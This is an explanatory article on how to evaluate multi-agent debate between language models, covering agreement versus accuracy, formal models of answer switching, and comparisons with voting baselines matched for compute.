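# How to evaluate multi-agent debate on factual, ethical and cross-cultural questions

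## What is multi-agent debate, and what would count as a gain from it?

In multi-agent debate, several language model agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise their own before the system settles on a final answer. Each agent is one instance of a language model with its own prompt, and usually all the agents run on the same base model. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a review of 141 studies, reports that this was true of 81.5% of the debate designs in them. Researchers have tried debate on arithmetic, medical exams, fact-checking, computer code and moral dilemmas, mostly in the hope that agents will catch one another's mistakes.

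Much later work builds on the version of multi-agent debate that Du and colleagues described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), which was meant to get a better answer from the agents. "Debate" also has an older use in AI safety, from Irving and colleagues' *AI safety via debate* (2018), where two agents compete to convince a human judge so that the judge can assess answers from a stronger model. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, treats these purposes, answer generation and oversight, as distinct.

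### One debate, step by step

Du and colleagues illustrate multi-agent debate with an arithmetic problem about a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems, which is 595. Suppose three agents attempt it.

Each agent first sees the question alone. Two of them work out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and arrive at 595. The third doubles the diamonds instead of the rubies, gets 350 emeralds, and answers 665. At this point no agent has seen any other agent's work, so the three answers are independent in the sense that none of them influenced another. (Copies of one model can still share a blind spot.)

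Next, the software running the debate pastes each agent's answer and working into the other agents' prompts and requests an updated answer. The third agent's prompt now contains two solutions that double the rubies. The agent may find and correct its mistake, or it may simply adopt the majority's answer. It reaches 595 in both cases, and the text it writes may look much the same. The software can repeat the exchange for further rounds, then takes the most common answer as final.

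Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write this down compactly. Let $y_{i,0}$ be agent $i$'s first answer to question $x$. In round $t$ the agent produces

$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)}),$$

where $R_i^{(t)}$ is the set of previous-round answers it can see, its own included, and $D$ stands for one round of debate. With $N$ agents and $T$ rounds, the final answer is $V(y_{1,T}, \ldots, y_{N,T})$, where $V$ picks the most frequent answer. Setting $T = 0$ leaves an independent vote: the most frequent answer among samples drawn with no exchange between them. When all the samples come from one model, the usual name is self-consistency. Every debate of this form therefore has a vote inside it, and Choi and colleagues found that the vote accounts for most of the improvement usually credited to debate.

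### Variants of the procedure

In the treasure chest example, all three agents revise at the same time, each working from the previous round. This is called parallel, or simultaneous, debate, and Motger and colleagues count it in 47.0% of designs. Another 42.4% are sequential, meaning that agents speak in turn and later speakers see what earlier ones have said. The two are mixed in 8.0% of designs. In a sequential debate, only the first speaker answers without seeing the other agents' answers, so anyone who wants an independent vote for comparison has to collect it separately.

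Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran both forms on dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one dilemma, a British man does not want to spend his house savings on a trip to Disneyland in Florida, and his girlfriend says the trip is a dealbreaker. The agents could choose from five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post lacks the information to decide. Gemini 2.0 Flash spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet blamed nobody, and GPT-4.1, having read both, sided with Claude. Gemini held its position in the second round, blamed both partners in the third, and agreed with the other two in the fourth that nobody was at fault. Nothing in the transcript shows whether Gemini's last verdict is better than its first.

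The agents decide the final answer collectively in 52.3% of the designs that Motger and colleagues catalogued, while a separate model acts as judge in 39.1%. Some designs use a judge only when the agents disagree. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), two agents gave first answers, exchanged written feedback and decided again. If their final decisions matched, that was the answer. If they differed, a larger model read the debate and chose. A judge of this sort makes it harder to attribute a good result to the debate, since the result may come partly from the judge's own knowledge.

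Designs also differ in how much agents see of each other's messages. In most, agents read the messages in full. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), a coordinating model instead condensed three medical analyses into a report of three to five sentences, which each agent read before voting again. That protocol always ends after one round, even if the agents still disagree, whereas Sachdeva and van Nuenen stopped a debate as soon as the agents agreed, or after four rounds. A high rate of final agreement is partly a result of the stopping rule when debates continue until agents agree or reach a round limit.

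### What each kind of question offers as a standard

An evaluator needs a standard to judge whether a debate improved an answer, and the available standards depend on the question.

Factual questions, here including arithmetic and exam questions, have correct answers that don't depend on what the agents conclude. The chest holds 595 gems, so a change from 665 to 595 is corrective and a change from 595 to 665 is harmful. The evaluator can count both kinds of change from the answer key, without reading the argument.

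The Disneyland dilemma has no such key, but forum members gave verdicts on it and, often, reasons. An evaluator can check whether the agents' verdict matches the human one, or whether their explanation includes the considerations that human readers think relevant, such as the savings or whether an ultimatum is fair. Neither check is as firm as checking a sum, because people disagree about moral verdicts, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen deliberately kept the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement among commenters. Their main analysis tracks how verdicts and the values behind them shift during debate, without scoring the verdicts as right or wrong.

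Answers to cross-cultural questions are judged by the standard of a particular population. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The story is labelled "no" (not acceptable) for Egypt, because the norm it is based on is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance and appreciation. The story doesn't name a country, so the same behaviour could have a different label for another country. Ki and colleagues ran their debates on these stories and scored the answers against the labels, much as in a factual test.

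Surveys provide a looser standard. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collects questions from two large international surveys, including one that asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. A strong economy was chosen by 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. Neither option is correct, even within one country, but an evaluator can compare the agents' answers with the reference distribution, the spread of answers that a population gives. By this standard, agents can agree unanimously and still match a population poorly. If five agents all pick democracy, their answers are very far from the Russian distribution and not close to the American one.

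Some questions have no standard at all, or none that the evaluator is willing to use. Qian ran debates on 50 questions from the same survey collection without treating any population's answer as the truth. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,400 questions on knowledge, moral judgement and safety, 700 of which have no reference answer. On those 700, a changed answer shows that something influenced the agent, but not whether the change was an improvement.

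### Agreement and epistemic gain

Agreement is the share of agents that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If three of five agents give that answer, agreement is 60%, and if all five do, it is unanimous, or 100%.

Epistemic gain is an improvement in the answer, measured against a stated standard, that comes from the exchange between agents. If $s$ is the score an answer earns under that standard, the gain is

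$$G = E[s(\text{answer with exchange})] - E[s(\text{answer without exchange})],$$

where $E$ is the average over questions and repeated runs, and the two systems should otherwise be as alike as possible. Most of the difficulty in evaluating debate sits inside the phrase "without exchange".

Debate can bring agents to full agreement without a corresponding gain, as an invented example shows. Five agents answer two questions, and on each they start with a 3 to 2 split between the right answer and one wrong answer. After reading each other's answers, the minority joins the majority.

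| | First answers | After debate | Agreement | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 3 right, 2 wrong | 5 right | 60% → 100% | right → right |
| Question B | 2 right, 3 wrong | 5 wrong | 60% → 100% | wrong → wrong |

The debate sharply increases agreement on both questions but doesn't improve accuracy, and the whole group now gives the same wrong answer on B. The majority is right on one of the two questions both before and after the debate. Five of the ten individual answers are also right both before and after, because two corrective changes on A cancel two harmful changes on B.

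Most tests contain more questions like A than like B, which makes the result easier to misread. In a test with eight questions like A and two like B, debate raises the share of individual answers that are right from 56% (28 of 50) to 80% (40 of 50). Anyone comparing the debate with a typical single agent would report a gain of 24 percentage points. But the majority answer was already right on 80% of the questions before the debate, so an evaluator could have got the same gain by taking a majority vote of the first answers.

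Real debates show traces of the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues ran three agents on questions from the US medical licensing exam and examined the cases where all three agreed after consultation. When the agents had already agreed beforehand, the final answer was right 81–94% of the time, depending on the model. When they had started 2 to 1, it was right only 58–63% of the time. Someone who saw only the final votes could not tell these cases apart. Part of the gap surely arises because harder questions produce more splits, but the final vote omits that sign of difficulty.

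It therefore makes sense to report agreement and correctness separately. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports three measures: how often agents become unanimous on questions where they first disagreed, how often that consensus is correct, and how accurate the majority vote is over all questions. In the two-question example, the agents would reach consensus 100% of the time, and that consensus would be correct 50% of the time.

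### What an evaluation has to establish

An evaluation first has to show that debate improved the answers by more than chance would explain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.4% after debate, while Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The p-value for GPT-5.2 was .044, just under the customary threshold of .05. If debate had no effect, four independent tests at that threshold would still have a close to one in five chance of producing at least one false positive. The improvement may well be real, but it needs to be replicated.

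An evaluation also has to show that the exchange between agents caused the improvement, because models often change their answers when simply asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao et al., 2026) measured how often this happens, using five GPT-4o agents and questions on which they had disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any other agent's answer, the agents changed their answer in about 37% of cases. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of these changes to debate. The rate is probably lower on easier questions.

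Batra and colleagues therefore ran the same agents for the same number of rounds without showing them each other's messages. Across three models, debate ended in a unanimous wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than this solitary reflection did. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote on the agents' first answers in two of the models. In the third, the advantage was smaller and statistically inconclusive.

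Finally, the standard has to be trustworthy. Hardly anyone doubts the 595 in the arithmetic example, but the Egyptian "no" is less certain. Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on community interviews, and had GPT-4 Turbo turn them into stories and labels. Human annotators checked a sample and endorsed 84.2% of the items they were asked to verify. That is a decent rate, but many Egyptians may still dispute some of the labels. If a label is wrong, agents that persuade each other to adopt it will be scored as improving even though they have moved away from the truth.

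## Why can agents agree more without being right more often?

In the two-question example above, agreement rose and accuracy stayed the same, but only because of the numbers chosen for it. Two formal models give reasons to expect something similar in real debates. One describes agents that count each other's answers as votes. The other tracks how often agents switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong, without modeling their beliefs.

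### Agents that count answers

Choi and colleagues represent an agent's opinion as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Take the treasure chest again, and suppose only two answers are in play: 595, which is right, and 665. Let $\alpha^{(1)}$ be the agent's weight on 595, $\alpha^{(2)}$ its weight on 665, and $S$ the sum of the two. The agent's belief in the right answer is

$$p = \frac{\alpha^{(1)}}{S}.$$

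With weights of 6 and 4, $p$ is 0.6. To answer, the agent first draws a pair of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It then picks an answer at random using that pair. The ratio of the weights sets the centre of the Dirichlet distribution, and their total sets how closely the draws cluster around it. Averaged over both steps, this agent gives the answer 595 in 60% of cases. The randomness represents the way language models often give different answers to the same question when sampled twice.

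In a round of debate, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, itself included. If it sees $n$ answers and $c$ of them are right, its new belief is

$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{\alpha^{(1)} + c}{S + n}.$$

With five agents, the belief rises to 11/15, or 0.73, if all five said 595. It stays at 9/15, or 0.6, if three did, and drops to 6/15, or 0.4, if none did. If each of the five is right with probability 0.6, the expected value of $c$ is $np = 3$. Since $\alpha^{(1)} = pS$,

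$$E[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's bankroll in a fair game. A lucky first round pushes every agent towards 595 and an unlucky one towards 665, but the pushes cancel on average because each agent is mixing its own belief with evidence from agents exactly as reliable as itself.

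The proof requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it can see, including itself. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition, but three agents in a line may not. Choi and colleagues give an example in which each agent starts with weights of 1 and 1, and only the agent at one end answers correctly. After one round, the beliefs along the line are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent sees an average of 0.383, slightly below its own 0.40, so its belief will tend to fall.

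Groups of mixed ability also violate the condition. A strong agent among weak ones tends to lose accuracy while the weak ones gain it. The group's pooled belief still stays the same if every agent starts with the same total weight and sees all the others. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes this result as neutrality under symmetry, which is fairer than saying that debate cannot help.

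### Why a vote gains anyway

A vote needs no change in anyone's belief. If five agents each answer 595 independently with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, and with 25 agents the figure is 84.6%. Individual errors are outnumbered more reliably as the group grows. With several options, the right answer doesn't even need a probability above one half, so long as it is the most likely one. Choi and colleagues prove that for $N$ agents, $K$ options and a gap $\Delta$ between the probabilities of the right answer and its closest rival,

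$$P(\text{vote is right}) \geq 1 - e^{-(\Delta\sqrt{N/K} - 1)^2}$$

whenever $N > K/\Delta^2$. This guarantee is loose. In the treasure chest example it applies only above 50 agents, although the exact calculation shows a gain with five. Voting also magnifies error when the wrong answer is the likelier one: five agents with a belief of 0.4 produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time.

The martingale concerns a single agent's belief, so it doesn't guarantee that a vote taken after debate will be as accurate as one taken before. In the example, one round of counting lowers the accuracy of the five-agent vote from 68.3% to 67.5%. All five agents have read the same five answers, so their errors overlap more.

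### Voting against debate on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested this with groups of five agents, running Qwen2.5-7B in one set of experiments and Llama3.1-8B in another. The seven benchmarks cover generated arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion (HellaSwag), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and picking the response that human annotators preferred (HH-RLHF). The vote used the answers the agents gave before any exchange.

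The table below gives accuracy in per cent. The debate column shows two rounds in which every agent saw all the others.

| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen, single | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, single | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Medicine (272) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
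| Formal logic (126) | 49.0 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF (300) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.7 |
| Average | 72.0 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 72.4 |

They also tried a sparse debate, in which agents saw only some of the others, and a centralised one, in which a central agent combined the answers and wrote the update. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks after 2, 3 and 5 rounds:

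| Kind of debate | Qwen (2 / 3 / 5 rounds) | Llama (2 / 3 / 5 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees all others | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Sparse | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Centralised | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |

All 18 debate averages are lower than the voting average for the same model, and longer debates mostly did worse. But these averages overstate voting's advantage. Qwen's entire gap comes from arithmetic; on the other six benchmarks, two-round debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. For Llama, voting still leads by 2.5 points without arithmetic. Some differences are also tiny, such as debate's two-question advantage for Qwen on formal logic. These results suggest that debate roughly ties with voting on multiple-choice questions and does clearly worse on calculation.

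Larger models gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the vote scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and the vote scored within about a point of each other on each of four benchmarks after one round. Debate did better when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring 84.2% on medicine against 82.4% for the vote.

Choi and colleagues also found that the method used to extract the final answer from an agent's text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. With an extraction method from earlier work, Qwen agents scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with voting. When the agents had to put their final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. Part of debate's reputation may therefore come from answers that the software failed to extract.

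The direct check of the martingale is less convincing than the comparison with voting. Choi and colleagues tracked the mean accuracy of the five agents from round to round, and in most cases it barely changed. Qwen's mean stayed within 0.2 points of 80.2% on medicine for five rounds, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. On arithmetic, single Qwen agents averaged 81.4%, but the mean in round 1 was 54.0%, which is hard to explain unless round 1 comes after the first exchange. If it does, the agents lost 27 points in a step that, under the theory, should not change accuracy on average.

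### A threshold for gains and losses

The counting model predicts no change on average. A model of switching from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's *PACE* (2026), which is mainly about fair cost comparisons between multi-agent and single-agent systems, allows both gains and losses. Let $p$ now be the expected share of agents that are right before a round. Let $a$ be the probability that a wrong agent makes a corrective change during the round, and $b$ the probability that a right agent makes a harmful one. Then

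$$p_{\text{next}} - p = a(1-p) - bp,$$

and accuracy falls whenever

$$p > p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose that in each round 20% of wrong agents switch to the right answer ($a = 0.2$) and 10% of right agents switch to a wrong one ($b = 0.1$), so that $p^*$ is 0.67. If 80 of 100 agents start out right, the first round produces 4 corrective changes and 8 harmful ones, and the group loses 4 points. If only 50 start out right, there are 10 corrective changes and 5 harmful ones, and the group gains 5 points. Each round multiplies the distance from $p^*$ by $1 - a - b = 0.7$, so both groups end up near 67%.

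Although these agents are twice as likely to fix an error as to abandon a right answer, debate still lowers the stronger group's accuracy because that group has far more right answers to lose. A group gains only if $a/b$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$. In the study described earlier, GPT-5.2 scored 84.85% before debate. At that starting accuracy, agents would have to be more than 5.6 times as likely to fix an error as to abandon a right answer for the group to gain.

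Estimating $a$ and $b$ from a debate and then using $p^*$ to explain its outcome is circular because, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows, the estimated threshold lies above the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy rose. The rates by themselves also don't show whether agents persuaded one another. Agents that ignored one another and drew fresh answers at 80% accuracy would have $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.2$ and $p^* = 0.8$. Distinguishing this from peer influence requires a no-peer control, which a later section covers.

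Constant rates are also implausible. A wrong agent facing four correct peers is surely more likely to switch than one facing a single correct peer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares constant influence with two alternatives. Under linear influence, the chance of a corrective change is $a$ times the share of peers that are right, and the chance of a harmful change is $b$ times the share that are wrong. Under convex influence, both shares are squared, so large majorities have a disproportionate pull. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$ throughout, and with the share of right peers equal to $p$, one round changes accuracy as follows:

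| Agents right at the start | Constant | Linear | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +14.0 points | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| 50% | +5.0 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| 80% | −4.0 | +1.6 | +2.2 |

With constant influence, debate helps weak groups and harms strong ones, while with convex influence it amplifies whatever lead already exists, so the two versions have different implications for which groups should debate. Linear influence with $a = b$ produces no expected change, which matches the martingale. The threshold $p^*$ is therefore useful as a warning that debate can harm strong groups, but it is a poor basis for forecasts. To choose between these versions, an evaluator has to record how many peers were right each time an agent switched answers.

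### When reasons or confidence carry weight

Neither model represents the content of an argument. In the counting model, a solution that correctly doubles the rubies and one that mistakenly doubles the diamonds each add 1 to a weight. A real agent might notice the mistake and move towards 595 even when most of its peers say 665. If agents did this regularly, the expected belief in the correct answer would rise, and the belief would no longer be a martingale.

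*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) extends the counting model by having each agent also add weights from a private critique, its own assessment of the exchange it has just read. The peers' answers still cancel out on average, but the agent's expected belief in the right answer rises if the critique puts a larger share of its weight on that answer than the agent's current belief does. The paper attributes the benefit of training models for debate to this upward drift and derives diminishing returns over successive rounds.

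However, reading other agents' arguments does not guarantee more accurate answers. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), a study of debate on mathematics, finds that an agent can switch from a right answer to a wrong one even when its peers' solutions contain useful information.

Debate can also stop being a martingale if answers are weighted by confidence. Suppose the starting weights are 6 for 595 and 4 for 665. Three agents then answer 595 with a confidence of 0.9, and two answer 665 with a confidence of 0.6. Adding each answer's confidence to the weights raises the belief in 595 from 0.6 to 8.7/13.9, or 0.63, while counting each answer as a full vote would leave it at 0.6. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that under this kind of update the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round, which makes the sequence a submartingale. The proof assumes that confident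 answers are right more often than the agents' answers in general.

Experiments conflict on whether real agents satisfy that assumption. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, confidence weighting and more varied first answers beat both plain debate and majority voting on six reasoning benchmarks. But in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, confidence-weighted debate scored 51.6% and plain debate 56.7%. This may be because a small model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

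Agents with different evidence could also gain from talking, since one agent's message might contain a fact that another lacks. The benchmarks that Choi and colleagues used give every agent the same question and nothing else.

### Protecting right answers

Choi and colleagues tried to steer debate towards correct answers by changing the update rule. In their oracle version, an agent that gives the right answer in any round keeps it for the rest of the debate, while wrong agents can still change. In five-round debates between Qwen agents that could all see each other's responses, this raised average accuracy from about 71% to 82.9%.

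The oracle needs the answer key, so it can't be used in practice. It probably also overstates what good arguments could achieve, because it locks in lucky guesses. An agent guessing at random between two options would pick the right one at least once in five tries 97% of the time, and would then keep it.

Two practical versions use the majority answer in place of the answer key. Under Choi and colleagues' Conformist rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. Under Follower, the agent adopts the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers afresh. In the same five-round set-up, Conformist averaged 75.2% and Follower 75.8%. Both improve on plain debate, but neither reaches the 76.9% that Qwen got from voting on the first answers. The same was true of shorter debates and of sparse ones. These rules seem to work mainly by keeping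 the debate from losing accuracy that the vote had already gained.

### Unanimous and wrong

The counting model explains flat accuracy better than it explains rising agreement. In the example with weights of 6 and 4, one round raises the chance that two agents give the same answer only from 52% to 53%. Agents that imitate each other converge much faster. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses a group in which, each round, every agent either keeps its answer or, with probability $\gamma$, copies another agent chosen at random. Expected accuracy never changes, because a copied answer is as likely to be right as the one it replaces. The group eventually becomes unanimous, and the unanimous answer is right with probability $p$, the accuracy of a single agent at the start. For five agents that each start at 60% accuracy, copying eventually lowers the accuracy of the majority vote from 68.3% to 60%.

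The loss comes from correlation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' answers, $N$ agents are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, in the sense that their average varies as much as the average of that many independent answers. With five agents and $\gamma = 0.5$, two rounds of copying bring $\rho$ to 0.31 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ to 2.2. A count of hands would still show five.

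After three rounds of plain debate on MMLU-Pro, the five Llama agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions (41 of 250), compared with 2.4% (6 of 250) for five independent draws. Overall accuracy barely differed. Stopping after the agents' first answers and taking a vote would have changed accuracy by −0.8 points (95% interval −5.1 to +3.4) and used 78.4% fewer tokens.

Debate also made the level of agreement a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured the average gap between the share of agents backing an answer and how often answers with that much backing were right. The gap was 27.1 points after debate and 7.9 points for five independent draws.

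The experiment covers one small model, and its comparison probably overstates how much peers increase unanimous errors, because the control agents answered only once and could not reconsider. In the debates of Batra and colleagues, whose control agents did reconsider, the excess was at most 7.4 points, rather than 14.

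## What should a debate be compared with?

A debate uses much more computation than a single answer. If three agents each answer, then answer again after reading one another's work, they make six calls to the model, and the second-round prompts are longer because they include that work. Extra calls tend to raise accuracy even when the agents exchange nothing, as voting did in Choi and colleagues' experiments. So when a debate beats a single answer, the reason may be the exchange or just the extra sampling.

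### Why a single answer is too weak

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six model calls per question. Its results for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, show how much the baseline matters. The model scored 65.3% when it answered directly and 74.7% with Du and colleagues' version of debate, an apparent gain of 9.4 points. But a single model given the instruction "Let's think step by step" scored 80.7%, and a vote over repeated samples with that instruction scored 82.1%.

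The same pattern appeared in a wider set of comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat the direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons. Against step-by-step prompting, which researchers call chain-of-thought, Du and colleagues' version was significantly better in only 5 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and significantly worse in 15. One exception was the mathematics benchmark MATH, where Du and colleagues' version scored 75.4% with GPT-4o-mini and the vote scored 74.0%.

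### A vote over the agents' first answers

Of the stronger baselines, a vote over the agents' first answers takes the least compute, because it needs no calls beyond those the debate already makes. If that vote does as well as the finished debate, the exchange between agents wasn't worth the extra calls. If the debate does better, it is harder to tell why, because the debate also used more calls.

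In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency, giving both the same number of generated answers. They ran three agents for two rounds on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and debate did not beat self-consistency. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues object in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) that this tested only one debate set-up on one rather narrow benchmark.

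### How many samples the debate's tokens would buy

A count of answers doesn't include the text that agents read, and a debating agent has to read its peers' messages as well as the question. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives how large a vote would have to be to use as many tokens as a debate.

Let $K$ be the number of agents and $T$ the number of rounds, now counting the independent first answers as round one. A debate with a single exchange therefore has $T = 2$. Suppose the prompt takes $c$ tokens and each answer takes $\ell$, so that one independent sample costs $c + \ell$. The debate makes $KT$ calls, each costing at least that much. From the second round on, each of the $K$ agents also reads $K - 1$ messages of $\ell$ tokens. The total is

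$$KT(c + \ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell.$$

Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples in a budget-matched baseline, a comparison system without exchange that gets the same resources:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c + \ell}.$$

Take the treasure chest problem with three agents and two rounds, and suppose the prompt and each answer take 200 tokens apiece. Then $r = 0.5$ and

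$$k = 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 9.$$

Counting the tokens directly gives the same result. The first round uses 3 × 400 = 1,200 tokens. In the second, each agent reads the prompt and two messages and writes an answer, which takes 800 tokens, or 2,400 for all three. The total of 3,600 tokens is enough for nine samples at 400 each. So the debate should be compared with a vote over nine samples, even though it has only three agents and produces only six answers.

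With five agents, three rounds and the same $r$, the number rises to 35. If the agents reread all the messages from every earlier round, including their own, it is about 53. The formula assumes that answers stay the same length throughout, so it is best used for planning. The final comparison should use the token counts in the logs.

### When a gain counts

Tokens are only one of the resources that a debate uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's evaluation method, PACE (short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation), has the evaluator record six for each system:

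- thinking tokens, which a reasoning model writes before its visible answer
- total tokens, read and written
- money
- running time
- independent samples
- calls to outside tools or checkers

The last item matters for one of the better debate results in Zhang and colleagues' tests. AgentVerse scored 85.6% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, compared with 78.1% for step-by-step prompting. But AgentVerse has an extra stage that runs the code and evaluates the result. A single model that could run its code might have improved too.

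A debate and a vote are so different that they will rarely match on all six resources. PACE therefore asks the evaluator to declare, before looking at the results, which resources the comparison will match. A gain counts only if the debate beats a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource. If a baseline used no more of any declared resource than the debate and did at least as well, the gain is ruled out. Otherwise, the comparison is inconclusive.

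Suppose the debate above, which uses as many tokens as nine samples, scores 70% on some test. If a three-sample vote scores 68%, the comparison doesn't show whether debating helped, because the vote used fewer tokens. If the same vote scores 71%, the evaluator can stop there, since the debate used more tokens and did worse. If a nine-sample vote scores 68%, the result supports a gain over voting, but there may be better ways to use 3,600 tokens without any exchange between agents. All these scores are estimates, so a difference of one or two points on a small test would not be enough to support a conclusion in any of the three cases.

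### One model with more room to think

One alternative to a debate is to let a single model reason for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require a model to combine several facts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed their results for four models, two benchmarks and six token budgets. With 100 thinking tokens, the multi-agent systems were 7.7 points ahead on average, but both kinds of system ran out of tokens before they finished reasoning. With 500 or more tokens, the multi-agent systems were 1.2 to 3.5 points behind.

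These averages make debate look worse than it was, because half of the comparisons involve a sequential system that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes as refinement of a single line of thought. Taken separately, debate was nearly tied, coming out 0.2 points ahead across all six budgets, including the 100-token budget, where the comparison was skewed in its favor.

### A curve of accuracy against cost

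A single baseline can be badly chosen or score poorly by chance. The most informative comparison is with a curve that shows how accurate a vote over sampled answers is at each level of compute, starting from one sample. The evaluator finds the vote's accuracy at the level of compute the debate used and subtracts it from the debate's accuracy.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drew such a curve for the Llama debates on MMLU-Pro described earlier, using up to 16 samples per question. He also tested mixture-of-agents, in which models write answers, other models read and combine them, and a last model writes the final answer.

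| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40.8% | 1,172 |
| Debate | 56.7% | 19,571 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 50.8% | 13,409 |
| Vote over 16 samples | 58.1% | 13,982 |

Debate scores 1.5 points below the curve (95% interval −6.5 to +3.5), although it appears to gain 15.9 points when compared with a single answer. Mixture-of-agents scores 7.2 points below the curve (−11.8 to −2.8). The test therefore gives fairly good evidence against mixture-of-agents with this model, but its results for debate are consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain.

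The debate used as many tokens as about 22 samples, more than the 16 available. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi later extended the pool to 24, which moved the debate's gap to −2.6 points (−7.9 to +2.6). With a pool of eight, the gap was +1.4 points (−3.3 to +6.1). These intervals all include zero, but an evaluator who stopped at eight samples would have reported debate as slightly ahead.

The experiment also included a single call that prompted the model to reason at greater length. This was a weak test of longer reasoning, because the model has no thinking mode and used fewer tokens with that prompt than without it.

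### Re-reading nine published studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also applied the PACE rule to nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations, only some of which were debates. Five of the studies compared the same configurations with both a single answer and a vote over samples, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it had no advantage over the vote.

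By his estimate, only 15 of those 53 wins were large enough to stand out from sampling noise, even against the single answer. Not all of the 70 wins that survived are real gains either, because the vote often used fewer resources than the system it was compared with.

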